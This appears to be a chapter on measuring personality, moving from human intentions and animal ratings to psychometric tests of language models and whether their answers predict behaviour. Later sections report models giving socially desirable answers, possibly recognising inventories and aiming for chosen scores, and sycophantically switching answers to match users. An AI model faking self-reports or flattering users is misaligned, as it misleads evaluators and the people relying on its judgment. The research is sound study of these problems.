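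Ajzen later built this into the theory of planned behaviour, which treats intention as the immediate cause of a deliberate act. The intention depends on three beliefs. Ana considers whether questioning the budget would be a good thing to do, whether people who matter to her would approve, and whether she could manage it. The last belief, which Ajzen calls perceived behavioural control, also helps predict the act directly, because people often fail to do what they intend when they had good reason to doubt they could.

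A 2001 meta-analysis by Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner found an average correlation of .47 between intention and behaviour. This is above Mischel's limit and far above the .10 correlation between self-control questionnaires and tasks. By the rule of thumb for continuous scores, about 66 of 100 people in the upper half on intention would also be in the upper half on behaviour.

The figure probably overstates how much intentions affect behaviour. Many of the studies asked people afterwards whether they had done what they intended, and the theory predicted behaviour less well when researchers had observed or recorded it. Intentions may also follow from habits. A woman who has gone to the gym every Monday for years will intend to go next Monday and probably will, but it isn't clear that her intention makes much difference.

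Ana's intention about the budget is also of little use for predicting how she will behave at a party in June, though her sociability score might help. The mismatch is much greater when researchers compare a general self-control questionnaire, which covers years of varied temptations, with a Stroop score, which comes from a few minutes of naming colours. In principle, a researcher could match them by asking people by how many milliseconds a conflicting word will slow them down in the next ten minutes, but hardly anyone would know.

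## Measuring animals, which cannot describe themselves

Someone who knows the animal, such as a zookeeper or field researcher, has to fill in the questionnaire for it, much as Ana's friend did for her. All the other evidence comes from the animal's behaviour. Carter, Marshall and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating animal personalities*, distinguish three methods: ratings, coding of natural behaviour and experimental tests.

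Observers rate animals much as they rate people. *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees* describes a questionnaire of 54 items, each a trait word with a short explanation. "Fearful", for example, means that the chimpanzee overreacts to real or imagined threats by screaming, grimacing or running away. Several keepers or researchers score each animal.

To code natural behaviour, a researcher first draws up an ethogram, a fixed list of acts such as grooming, threatening and retreating. The researcher then follows one animal at a time and records each listed act when it happens.

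In a test, every animal faces the same situation. The researcher may put an unfamiliar object in the animal's enclosure, release the animal into an empty arena (called an open field), or startle it and time how long it stays in its shelter.

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, often use ratings. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects survival and reproduction, mostly use coding and tests. The choice of method also varies with the species. Carter and colleagues cite a review by Samuel Gosling in which ratings were rarer in studies of fish and insects than in studies of primates, probably because keepers may know a chimpanzee for decades, while hardly anyone gets to know an individual cricket.

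### Whether an animal behaves the same way twice

A bird that avoids a new object today may approach it tomorrow. Before biologists call a difference between animals personality, they check that it lasts. Their usual measure is repeatability, the share of all the variance in a behaviour that lies between individuals:

$$R = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose a researcher times how long three birds take to approach an unfamiliar object, testing each bird twice. One bird takes 2 and 4 minutes, another 7 and 5, and the third 8 and 10. Each bird's two times have a variance of 2. The birds' averages are 3, 6 and 9 minutes, which have a variance of 9. Averaging two tests halves the variance within birds but doesn't remove it, so 1 of that 9 is noise. The variance between birds is therefore 8, and repeatability is 8/(8 + 2), or .80.

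Real animals are less consistent. *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others* reports that the activity of wild crickets tested in the laboratory had a variance of 2.09 between individuals and 4.63 within individuals. That gives a repeatability of about .31, so more than two thirds of the variance came from the same cricket behaving differently from one test to the next.

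In 2009, Bell, Hankison and Laskowski combined 114 studies of many species and found an average repeatability of .37, with wide variation. According to *The role of individual behavioral traits on fishway passage attempt behavior*, their estimates averaged about .25 for activity and .5 for exploration. Fish also averaged about .25, and cold-blooded animals in general were less consistent than warm-blooded ones, perhaps because their behaviour depends more on their surroundings.

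Newer studies report similar figures. *Parasites influence the physiology and personality in a small mammal (Ochotona curzoniae)* reports a repeatability of about .33 each for boldness, exploration and docility in 30 plateau pikas, small relatives of rabbits. With so few animals, the true values could be anywhere from about .1 to .55. *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants across time* reports significant repeatability, from .14 to .42, for five of ten behaviours in 34 elephants. The social occasion often explained more of the variation in behaviour than differences between individuals did. It accounted for about half of the variance in retreating, while individual differences accounted for almost none.

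Repeatability is the same ratio as reliability, but biologists don't have to treat the variance within individuals as error. A cricket that moves more on a warm day really is more active that day. Still, a single test with a repeatability of .37 ranks individuals poorly. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five such tests would have a repeatability of about .75.

High repeatability also doesn't show what causes the consistent behaviour. An animal with a bad leg will be slow to approach a new object every time, however bold it is.

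### Ratings compared with behaviour

Uher and Asendorpf (2008), in *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, measured personality in 20 apes at Leipzig Zoo (five each of bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans) using both ratings and behaviour. They drew the traits from published descriptions of ape behaviour, so they included some that human inventories barely cover, such as interest in food.

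The apes went through 14 tests. In one, a masked experimenter came in silently and offered food with gloved hands. In another, the ape had to find small pieces of food hidden around a room. The researchers gave most tests four to six times and also watched the apes in their social groups.

Ten keepers rated the apes with two kinds of item. One kind described an act, such as touching new objects at length. The other used only an adjective, such as "curious". Across 17 traits, the behaviour items correlated with recorded behaviour at .56 on average and the adjectives at .35. Here are some of the traits:

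| Trait | Behaviour items and recorded behaviour | Adjective and recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | .73 | .61 |
| Curiosity | .72 | .55 |
| Playfulness | .57 | .43 |
| Friendliness to other apes | .63 | −.06 |
| Vigilance | .33 | −.15 |

The keepers knew which apes groomed and sat close to other apes, but those were not the apes they called friendly, so they apparently meant something else by the word.

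Each figure in the table is rough because it comes from at most 20 apes. Pooling four species may also have raised the correlations. If gorillas play less than bonobos, for example, keepers who rated apes' playfulness by species alone would still seem to have judged individuals well.

The correlation of .56 is still far above the correlation of about .10 between self-control questionnaires and laboratory tasks in people. Uher and Asendorpf averaged results over many test sessions, and their behaviour items asked about the same acts they recorded. They also mention James King and Aurelio Figueredo's argument that zoo animals are easier to study than people, because researchers can sample only a few parts of a person's life.

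Carter and colleagues tested 58 wild baboons in Namibia. Seven observers who had followed the baboons for months rated each one on a scale from shy to bold. The researchers then left an unfamiliar food, such as a dyed boiled egg, in front of each baboon while it was foraging, and filmed its response. None of the observers saw these tests.

The baboons' responses varied on two independent dimensions. One, mainly how long a baboon inspected and handled the food, correlated at .56 with the boldness ratings. The other, mainly how quickly it approached, was unrelated to the ratings, although many people would consider a quick approach the clearest sign of boldness.

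Carter and colleagues also list earlier comparisons of ratings with tests. Boldness ratings of 15 fallow deer correlated at .79 with a test. Among 53 black rhinoceroses, 12 of 48 correlations between ratings and tests were significant, and among 44 cheetahs, 22 of 75 were. Chance alone would produce about two and four significant correlations, respectively, but most of the pairs showed no clear relationship.

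Agreement between ratings and behaviour was also lower for capuchin monkeys. In *Observations versus assessments of personality*, Uher and Visalberghi (2016) collected ratings of 150 capuchins but compared them with behaviour only in a group of up to 26 in Rome, most of which they recorded for about 31 hours each. Ratings on behaviour items and ratings on adjectives each correlated with recorded behaviour at just under .40, and with each other at .73. The same raters filled in both kinds of item, so a method effect probably accounts for part of the .73.

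### Whether raters project human traits onto animals

Ratings of animals may describe the rater's ideas about people, and the capuchin study gives some of the best evidence for this. Raters judged males to be about 1.3 standard deviations less anxious than females, but in the monkeys' recorded behaviour, males were if anything slightly more anxious. Raters also considered males more competitive, curious and persistent, while the behavioural measures showed none of these differences. Younger monkeys behaved far more impulsively than older ones, but the ratings didn't reflect this.

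Monkeys don't know how people expect males to behave, so a sex stereotype in the ratings has to come from the raters. But this comparison included only 27 monkeys, and the tests may have missed signs of anxiety that the raters saw in daily life. The raters also got some sex differences right, such as the males' greater aggression.

Six of the raters later explained what the items meant to them, and their explanations varied widely. One item, about being quickly on the spot when there is food, was meant to measure interest in food, but one rater took it to describe a monkey that was alert, vigilant, fast and dominant.

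"Projection" can refer to several different errors, which affect ratings in different ways. One is attributing more emotion to animals than other people do, as less socially integrated people did in *Experience with animals, religion, and social integration predict anthropomorphism across five countries*. A keeper with this tendency might rate every monkey as more anxious, but that wouldn't change how the monkeys rank.

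Raters might also project their own personalities onto the animals. Because raters differ, projection should make them disagree about the same animal, yet reviews find that they agree about as well as people do when they rate other people. Agreement varies by trait, however. In Uher and Visalberghi's capuchin study, even averaged ratings had a reliability of only .42 for "anxious" and .34 for "vigilant".

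Kwan, Gosling and John (2008), in *Anthropomorphism as a special case of social perception*, tested for this kind of projection. People projected their views of themselves onto dogs, but no more strongly than onto other people. The same researchers had found in 2003 that judgments of dogs were as accurate as judgments of humans, as measured by internal consistency, agreement between judges and correspondence with outside evidence. In 2012 the psychologist Alexander Weiss and others statistically removed each rater's own habits from ratings of chimpanzees and orangutans. The personality factors remained much the same, so those habits had not produced them.

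The raters could still all share a stereotype, which would increase their agreement, but two other findings make it unlikely that this explains most of the ratings. Uher and Asendorpf found that keepers agreed more about traits they had more opportunity to observe, with correlations of .63 and .67 for the two kinds of item. The Realistic Accuracy Model predicts this pattern, whereas raters can apply a stereotype without observing the animal. Ratings also predict behaviour that the raters didn't judge. Weiss (2026), in *On Great Ape Personality Structure*, cites a study in which chimpanzees rated as more conscientious engaged more with a touchscreen learning task and were less likely to drop out.

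Raters don't simply apply human sex roles to every species. *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees* reports that female bonobos are rated more assertive than males, which fits the females' higher social standing. This finding is weaker evidence about individuals, because anyone who has read about bonobos would expect females to be more assertive.

Raters therefore seem to mix some human stereotypes with real knowledge of the animals. The capuchin results suggest that researchers should be especially cautious about sex differences that appear only in ratings.

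### One name for two traits, two names for one

Tests avoid the rater's stereotypes, but a researcher still has to decide what a test measures. Researchers commit the jingle fallacy when they use one name for two different traits, and the jangle fallacy when they use two names for the same trait. Both are common in animal research, as Carter and colleagues explain in the review that described the guppies.

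"Boldness" is an example of a jingle, a single name used for different traits. Researchers have measured it by responses to new objects, new places and predators, as if these were interchangeable. In mountain chickadees, exploring a new object didn't correlate with exploring a new place. In pumpkinseed sunfish, the reaction to a threatening object didn't correlate with the reaction to a new food. Someone comparing boldness in sunfish and chickadees may therefore be comparing different traits.

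The jangle fallacy can arise from a single test. Some researchers say an animal's response to a new object measures boldness, and others say it measures exploration. If both groups use the same test, their findings about "boldness" and "exploration" may be about the same trait.

An experiment with sticklebacks shows how a control can reveal that a trait has been misnamed. To measure boldness towards a predator, the researchers watched how the fish explored with a predator in the next compartment. The fish behaved no differently when that compartment was empty. The test was measuring a response to a changed environment, so the researchers renamed the trait.

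Small details of a test can also change what it measures. An animal's behaviour in an open field probably reflects curiosity if it can enter from its home cage and go back when it likes, but is more likely to reflect fear if a researcher puts it there with no way out. An open space may not seem dangerous to a species whose predators hunt in dense vegetation.

A missing correlation between two tests doesn't settle whether they measure the same trait, because an animal may be bold about food and timid about predators. Carter and colleagues recommend checking convergent and discriminant validity by adding a third test and predicting in advance which tests should correlate and which should not. If the response to a new object reflects exploration, it should correlate with behaviour in an open field but not with aggression towards other animals. If it reflects boldness, they would expect the opposite.

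A test can give repeatable results without measuring the trait it is named after. In the cricket study, shyness in the laboratory had a repeatability of .25 but didn't predict shyness in the wild. Laboratory measures of activity and exploration did predict the same traits in the wild.

Michael Minkov (2026) argues that the Big Five human personality traits don't suit great apes, because questionnaire items group together differently in each species and even in different studies of chimpanzees. He proposes comparing single, simple traits instead.

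Weiss, whose own studies are among those Minkov criticizes, replies that nobody claimed the factors were identical. In King and Figueredo's 1997 study of chimpanzees, "lazy" went with low extraversion, whereas in people it goes with low conscientiousness. Chimpanzees have no duties to neglect, as a lazy person does, so the raters probably meant only that the animal was inactive. Weiss compares a name like "extraversion" to "forelimb", which can refer to an arm, a wing or a flipper.

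Weiss also finds errors in Minkov's comparison. Minkov reports that "bullying" never fell on the same factor in four studies of chimpanzees. When Weiss adds four studies that Minkov left out, bullying belongs to a dominance factor in 57% to 86% of the comparable studies, depending on how one counts two doubtful cases. But Weiss acknowledges that neuroticism and openness did not replicate well with the original chimpanzee questionnaire. Researchers added items for both, with partial success. The choice of items matters, since one older list of adjectives gave three factors in chimpanzees and a longer list gave six.

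### What outside evidence can't replace

Ratings and behaviour together can show that animals of one species differ in lasting ways, and roughly how they rank. In some respects this is easier than with people, because a gorilla doesn't try to impress the person who rates it, and a researcher can watch much of a captive animal's life.

Comparing species is harder because keepers who call an orangutan sociable are probably comparing it with other orangutans, so its score can't show whether it is more sociable than a chimpanzee. Uher and Visalberghi point out that recorded behaviour can be compared directly because it has fixed units, such as acts per hour. However, an hour spent alone may mean something different in a species that usually lives alone.

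The lack of self-report matters most for measuring feelings. Vazire found that people judge their own anxiety more accurately than their friends judge it, but animals cannot report theirs. A capuchin that paces and scratches before feeding time could be anxious or just eager. Bodily measures can help a little. Researchers had long treated defecation in an open field as a sign of fear when a 1973 study compared it with animals' physiological responses and supported that interpretation. Such evidence can link an act to bodily stress, but researchers still have to infer what the stress feels like to the animal.

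## What a language model's questionnaire answers reflect

Unlike a capuchin, a language model can rate its own anxiety, and a researcher can ask it to do so as often as they like. In most studies, the researcher sends the model one item, such as "I am the life of the party", with instructions and a rating scale, and asks for a single number. Each item usually goes into a new session so that the model can't see its earlier answers. The researcher then runs the whole inventory several times and averages the scores.

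Giving a model the same questionnaire several times is useful because models normally choose their words partly at random. If a model gives "4" a probability of 70% and "5" a probability of 30%, repeating the prompt will eventually produce both. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) left this randomness on and gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times in English and five times in Chinese. Other researchers switch it off, so that the model always gives its most probable answer, or compare the probabilities of the possible answers directly, without having the model write one.

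Models often fail to give a number. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, found that eight early models refused about half the items on standard human inventories when they could reply freely, and about 30% when the items were multiple choice. Shao's team asked newer models up to five times per item and still got no valid answer for 13% of items, with rates of 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The models often left extraversion items unanswered but rarely skipped items about dominating others, so a model's extraversion score may rest on the few items it answered. The procedure also gives the same score to a model that answers 3 after declining four times and one that answers 3 immediately.

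### Who the respondent is

When a person fills in a personality inventory, it is clear whom the answers describe. A language model's answers could describe the trained network, its default persona, a persona the researcher has assigned, or only the session in which the model produced them. Researchers have treated a model both as one individual whose answers vary a little and as a population from which each prompt draws a different member. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ask which of these describes GPT-4.

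The choice can completely change a result. Suppose two models each fill in the sociability scale twice, once as the default assistant and once as a burnt-out employee:

| | Default assistant | Burnt-out employee |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 4.2 | 2.2 |

If we treat the two networks as the individuals, each has two very different scores, and their averages are almost the same, at 3.0 and 3.2. The estimated repeatability is then zero by the method biologists use for birds and crickets. If we treat the two personas as the individuals, each gets nearly the same score from both networks, and repeatability is about .99.

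Each choice of respondent also implies a different retest and a different kind of error:

| Respondent | Individuals to compare | Retest | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Different networks | Same network, with various prompts and personas | Changes caused by the prompt or persona |
| Default persona | Different models' assistants | New session with no persona assigned | Chance and small changes of wording |
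| Assigned persona | Different descriptions | Same description in a new session | Departures from the description |
| One session | Different conversations | Same items later in the conversation | Changes within the conversation |

A weakness of retesting a model within one session is that its first set of answers is still in its context, so it may simply repeat them.

The default persona is probably the most relevant one to test for someone who wants to know what a chatbot is like to use. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) choose it for that reason in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, though they still consider it an open question what counts as an individual model.

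### Consistent answers from assigned personas

The best evidence in favour of the scores comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

The researchers tested 18 models, using the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers. To study reliability they needed respondents who differed, so they put a short biography before each item and told the model to answer in a way that matched it. One biography described someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. Combining 50 biographies with five wordings of the instructions and five ways of presenting the answer options gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each simulated respondent completed two Big Five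 inventories, one with 300 items and one with 44, and 11 questionnaires on related subjects such as aggression and creativity.

Models tuned to follow instructions did well, especially the larger ones. In a tuned version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), reliabilities averaged in the mid to high .90s. The untuned version of the same size had alphas, a measure of reliability, between −.55 and .67. In the largest tuned PaLM and in GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two inventories correlated at .90 on average, well above the correlations between different traits. Among the larger models, simulated respondents who scored higher on agreeableness also reported less aggression, as more agreeable people do.

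The researchers could also steer the scores by describing the respondent with adjectives such as "silent" or "talkative", adding words like "a bit" or "extremely" to set one of nine levels. In 11 of 12 models, the requested level correlated with the resulting score at .80 or more on average. The largest tuned PaLM's scores differed by an average of 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest levels.

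A habit of agreeing can't easily explain these results, because the longer inventory has almost as many reversed items as normal ones. The larger models must have been responding to what the items meant. However, the correlations are across 1,250 simulated respondents within one model, each with an assigned persona. They show that the model can keep a character consistent over hundreds of separate questions, but not what the model is like without an assigned persona.

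Some of the consistency may also come from the prompts. Each simulated respondent kept the same instructions and answer format throughout, so if a model gives higher ratings when the options are letters instead of numbers, that effect appears in the analysis as a lasting difference between respondents.

### Agreeing with an item and its opposite

Sühr and colleagues studied default personas as well as assigned ones, and their results were much less favourable. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five inventory and compared the answers with those of about a million people. After reversing the reverse-keyed items, they subtracted each respondent's average on those items from the average on the normal ones. Someone who answers consistently scores about 0, and someone who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of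 people, and the other two models scored about 1.5. The models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted.

The researchers then collected 100 completed copies of the BFI-2, the inventory Ana filled in, from each model in each of three set-ups. Two used assigned personas. In the third, they fixed the first answer and let the model continue. In human data, a method closely related to factor analysis sorts the items into five groups, one per trait, with normal and reversed items pointing in opposite directions. This pattern did not appear for any model in any set-up. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the inventory lacks measurement invariance between people and models, so the same score can't mean the same thing for both. A hundred respondents is a small sample for 60 items, but chance alone is unlikely to have obscured such a strong pattern in every case.

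Those models are now old. Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models, including GPT-5.4 and a Claude Opus model, and compared them with 20,993 people. They separated each respondent's trait from what they call response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item says. If *F* is a respondent's average raw answer to the normal items and *R* the average raw answer to the reversed ones, then on a five-point scale

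$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{F - R}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F + R}{2} - 3$$

For Ana's answers to the sociability items, the bias is the half point that a correction for acquiescence would take off.

*F* and *R* will correlate negatively in a group whose members differ mainly in the trait, and positively in one whose members differ mainly in bias. Under the researchers' model, bias accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the differences, where *r* is the correlation between *F* and *R*. For neuroticism, *r* was −.82 among people and .68 among language models, so bias accounted for 9% and 84% of the differences, respectively. Across the Big Five, it accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of the differences between language models.

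Some models leaned towards disagreeing, so the bias isn't simply a tendency to please. Stronger models were biased too. Among the 46 open models, whose weights anyone can download, larger ones were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The ten commercial models had about half the average bias of the open ones, but still more than twice that of the average person.

This bias can make a scale look reliable. Meyer and colleagues calculated internal consistency (alpha) for 29 measures of personality and risk-taking. When all or nearly all the items pointed the same way, the models' alphas reached .85 to .96. When half the items were reversed, alpha fell to about zero. The invented inventory about rain, maps, tea and dreams showed the same pattern.

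Serapio-García and colleagues found high reliabilities on a 300-item inventory, but they compared many characters played by a single model, and the model's answers changed with the character. The results above come from comparing different models, each answering as its default persona, so the two findings may not conflict. If default personas differ little in the traits an inventory covers, even a moderate response bias will account for most of the differences between their scores.

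### What separates one model from another

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) assessed whether the items of five Big Five inventories were suitable for language models. They found that the original items, written for humans, were unsuitable, but versions adapted for models could be suitable. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores.

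When differences between models account for only 3% of the variance, knowing which model produced a score does little to predict the score. It may still be possible to tell the models apart. If all models score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, the gap between those traits adds a lot to the total variance without affecting comparisons between models. Whether 3% is enough to rank the models depends on how much of the remaining variance is error.

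Four of the five scales also appeared to measure the same difference between models. They correlated with one another at .92 or higher, so a model that scored above the others on one of these traits almost always did so on the other three.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for a common difference between models across 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy to well-being. Fifty models answered the questionnaires one item at a time. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, and the next largest for 12.0%.

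To identify the dimension, the researchers had three psychology interns, who didn't know the hypothesis, rate items on six properties. Two of the properties predicted how strongly agreement with an item was related to the dimension. Models that scored high on the dimension tended to agree more with items about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations. They agreed less with items that make the respondent look good, and this relationship was stronger.

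The models' answers when asked to respond as a typical human supported the first finding. If models differ partly in whether they claim to have experiences, they should disagree less when describing someone else. The researchers took the items on which disagreement fell and averaged each model's original answers to them, giving more weight to items where it fell further. This average correlated at .86 with the dimension.

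Suppose one model gives a 1 to "I often feel overwhelmed" because it declines to claim feelings, while another gives a 4 because it readily describes itself in human terms. The first would score as emotionally stable and the second as neurotic, although they may differ only in how they treat questions about experience. Plisiecki and colleagues stress that agreeing with such items doesn't show that a model has the experiences they describe.

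Their explanation is only partial, since all six properties together accounted for 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the dimension. The 47.1% also depends on the researchers' decision to weight items by the main pattern in the models' own answers instead of using the usual human scoring. This weighting probably favours finding something common to all the questionnaires. Developers don't seem to set a model's position on the dimension deliberately, since Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro were far apart.

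### Answers that make a model look good

In 2024, Salecha and colleagues reported that language models show social desirability bias on Big Five inventories. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) review the later evidence in *LLMs Aren't Human* and find the same profile in most studies: high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and low neuroticism. Results for extraversion are mixed.

Post-training seems to contribute to models' desirable scores. In the study of 244 models, Zierahn and colleagues found that tuned versions had more desirable scores than the same models before tuning. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern beyond the Big Five, with high scores for fairness and avoiding harm and low scores for dominance and sadistic impulses.

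In people, the term implies a gap between the answer and the truth. But developers train assistants to be helpful and polite, so a high agreeableness score could accurately describe the default persona. The questionnaire can't distinguish a model that is agreeable from one that only describes itself that way, so researchers need to compare its answers with its behaviour.

The models may also recognise the test. According to *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), most of the models it examined had learned common inventories in training. The study tested whether they knew the items, understood the scoring and could aim for a particular score. A model doesn't necessarily use this knowledge, but it could make faking easier than it was for the students who faked for $25, who had to work out for themselves which answers would suit the job.

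### Changes of wording, format and setting

Small changes to a question can alter a model's answer. Lee and colleagues tested this on their eight early models with a 44-item Big Five inventory. Paraphrasing an item changed 23% of answers, using different instructions changed 37%, and reversing the order of the options changed 62%. Reversing the options doesn't change the question, so many of the original answers must have depended on an option's position in the list.

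Newer models are still sensitive to wording, some more than others. When Shao's team rewrote the instructions without changing their meaning, GPT-5.4's scores changed relatively little and some other models' scores changed more. The team ran the second version two months after the first, so updates to the models could explain part of the difference. When tested in Chinese, models tended to score higher on extraversion and lower on agreeableness and emotional stability, and they left fewer items unanswered.

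In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied the situation and kept the questions the same. They tested four models and two agent systems, which wrap one of those models in extra software and instructions so that it can carry out tasks. They told each system that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had just gone through one of six life events, such as marriage or losing a job. Each system took a 60-item Big Five inventory, with a maximum score of 60 per trait, before and after the change.

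With no situation given, scores hardly varied over five trials. Specifying a place shifted them by amounts that depended on the system. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained up to 10 points in openness and extraversion. GPT-4o-mini typically lost about 2 points in conscientiousness, but AutoGen, an agent system running on the same GPT-4o-mini, lost nearly 20 in several places. GPT-4o-mini and AutoGen count as one individual that reacted in two very different ways if the respondent is the trained network, but as two individuals if the respondent is the persona that the instructions and software produce.

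A questionnaire score that changes with the setting can still reflect a trait, since people also talk more at a party than in a queue. The change is harder to interpret in a language model, because the setting is only a sentence in its prompt. If that sentence describes a bar, the model may be predicting how a person in a bar would fill in the questionnaire.

### Six criteria for a trait

In *LLMs Aren’t Human*, Zierahn and colleagues collect six criteria that psychologists use to define personality traits and compare them with research on models:

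| Criterion | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| Traits are internal | Answers are often consistent, but may only reproduce patterns in the training text |
| They are stable over time | Few studies, with conflicting results |
| They are consistent across situations | Scores change with the prompt, the assigned persona and the conversation partner |
| Individuals differ | Most models share one desirable profile |
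| They influence behaviour | Assigned personas change behaviour, but self-reports don't consistently predict it |
| They summarize a person well | Many items don't apply to models, which often refuse to answer them |

The review concludes that language models do not fully meet any of the six criteria. That is a demanding standard, since people's behaviour also varies between situations and their trait scores often predict it only modestly. The verdict also depends on whether the respondent is taken to be the network or its default persona. The review counts it as inconsistency when a model told to be introverted gives introverted answers. This is a fair objection if the trait is supposed to belong to the network, but it is irrelevant to whether the default persona is consistent when nobody has asked for another one.

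Shao and colleagues provide the best evidence against the verdict on stability and individual differences. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on four of the five runs of their questionnaires, then used it to predict from the answers alone which model had produced the fifth. It was right 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A classifier trained on the English answers identified the model behind up to 78% of the Chinese ones. These models had stable and different profiles, at least during the week in April 2026 when the main runs took place.

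But a profile can be recognisable without measuring the traits named on the questionnaire. The classifier identified the model 67% to 78% of the time just from which items the model had left unanswered. Response bias could also help identify a model, because Meyer and colleagues found that it is stable within a model. Repeating a test is less informative for a model than for a person, because a person may change between tests but a network with fixed weights does not. Sending the network the same prompt again mainly shows how much chance affects its answers.

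Current Big Five scores are poor measures of human traits in language models, because the items don't group as they do in people and response bias dominates comparisons between models. This doesn't show that models have no traits. *Machine individuality* (2026) looked for differences without a personality inventory, by having many models rate the same words. It separated the variance in ratings into what the models shared, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and each model's particular reactions to particular words. Those particular reactions made up 16.9% of the variance, more than chance would produce. They distinguish individual models, but a reaction to one word doesn't establish a general tendency.

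Zierahn and colleagues suggest looking for traits that suit models better, such as how strictly a model follows instructions, how it writes and how readily it adapts to the user. Such traits could probably meet several of the criteria. A researcher could meet the criterion of individual differences by choosing characteristics on which models are known to differ, and could describe them in terms that make sense for software. Stability over time would be easy to establish for a fixed version, though an update might create a new individual.

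Consistency across situations would be a harder test. Suppose a researcher measures strictness by how often models keep to a word limit when writing emails, summaries and stories. All of them might do worse on stories, but the strictest model on emails should still be among the strictest on stories. It should also rank high on other kinds of instruction, such as a ban on certain words, since otherwise the researcher has only measured how well models count. Even a consistent ranking wouldn't show that the trait is internal. To show that, researchers would need to find something in the network that produces strict behaviour across these tasks, and show that changing it changes the behaviour.

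## Whether a language model's answers predict what it does

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 post-trained language models behave as they describe themselves. The models ranged from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Each model filled in a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which means controlling one's impulses and working steadily towards goals. It also did tasks adapted from psychology:

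| Behaviour | What the model does | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over; good cards earn points, and a bad one costs points and ends the game | Number of cards |
| Stereotyping | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two groups, such as Black and White | How unevenly pleasant and unpleasant words fall |
| Overconfidence | Answers factual questions and rates its confidence from 0 to 10 | Confidence compared with accuracy |
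| Inconsistency | Sees its own answer again and gives a second confidence rating | Difference between the two ratings |
| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma yes or no, then answers again after a user takes the opposite side | How often it switches |

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user's opinion instead of its own judgment. The dilemmas have no objectively correct answer, so a model that changes its answer can't be correcting a mistake.

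The researchers tested each model three times under each combination of three standing instructions (such as "You are a helpful assistant") and three levels of randomness in word choice, making 27 runs in all. They predicted the direction of each link between a trait and a behaviour from research on people, which has found, for example, that extraverts take more risks and agreeable people give way more readily.

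About 24% of the links were statistically significant, more than chance would produce. But only 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, and chance alone would give 50%. Higher agreeableness went with less sycophancy among the six smaller models but with more among the six larger ones. Of the individual models, only the largest Qwen model was clearly above chance, matching the human direction for 82% of its links. GPT-4o matched 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%.

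Han and colleagues also gave the questionnaires to the six smaller models before post-training. After post-training, the models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Their scores varied less from run to run on every trait except agreeableness. The relationships between scores also became more like those in people. Self-regulation rose with conscientiousness, openness, agreeableness and extraversion and fell with neuroticism, whereas before post-training it had a clear relationship only with conscientiousness and agreeableness.

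This pattern could reflect either a developing personality or a growing preference for desirable answers, since self-regulation and low neuroticism both make a respondent look good. The researchers tested behaviour only after post-training, so their results can't show whether training brought the models' answers closer to their behaviour or further from it.

### Whether the Big Five are too broad

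Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too. We would not expect Ana's extraversion score to predict how many cards she will turn over, so it may be unfair to expect a language model's score to predict how many it will turn over.

Breadth can explain why most of the links were not significant, but it is a worse explanation for why only about half of the significant ones pointed in the predicted direction. If agreeable models were even slightly more sycophantic, chance would keep many links from reaching significance, but most of those that did should still point in the predicted direction. Some of the predictions may themselves be wrong. Han's team expected self-regulation to increase sycophancy because skilful flattery takes effort, and it is hard to see why that would apply to a language model.

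Much the same team took up the objection in a second study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and stereotyping. Besides a Big Five inventory, they used questions about particular acts, modelled on Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour. For example, a model rates how strongly it intends to turn over cards carefully in a specific card game, rather than how cautious it is in general.

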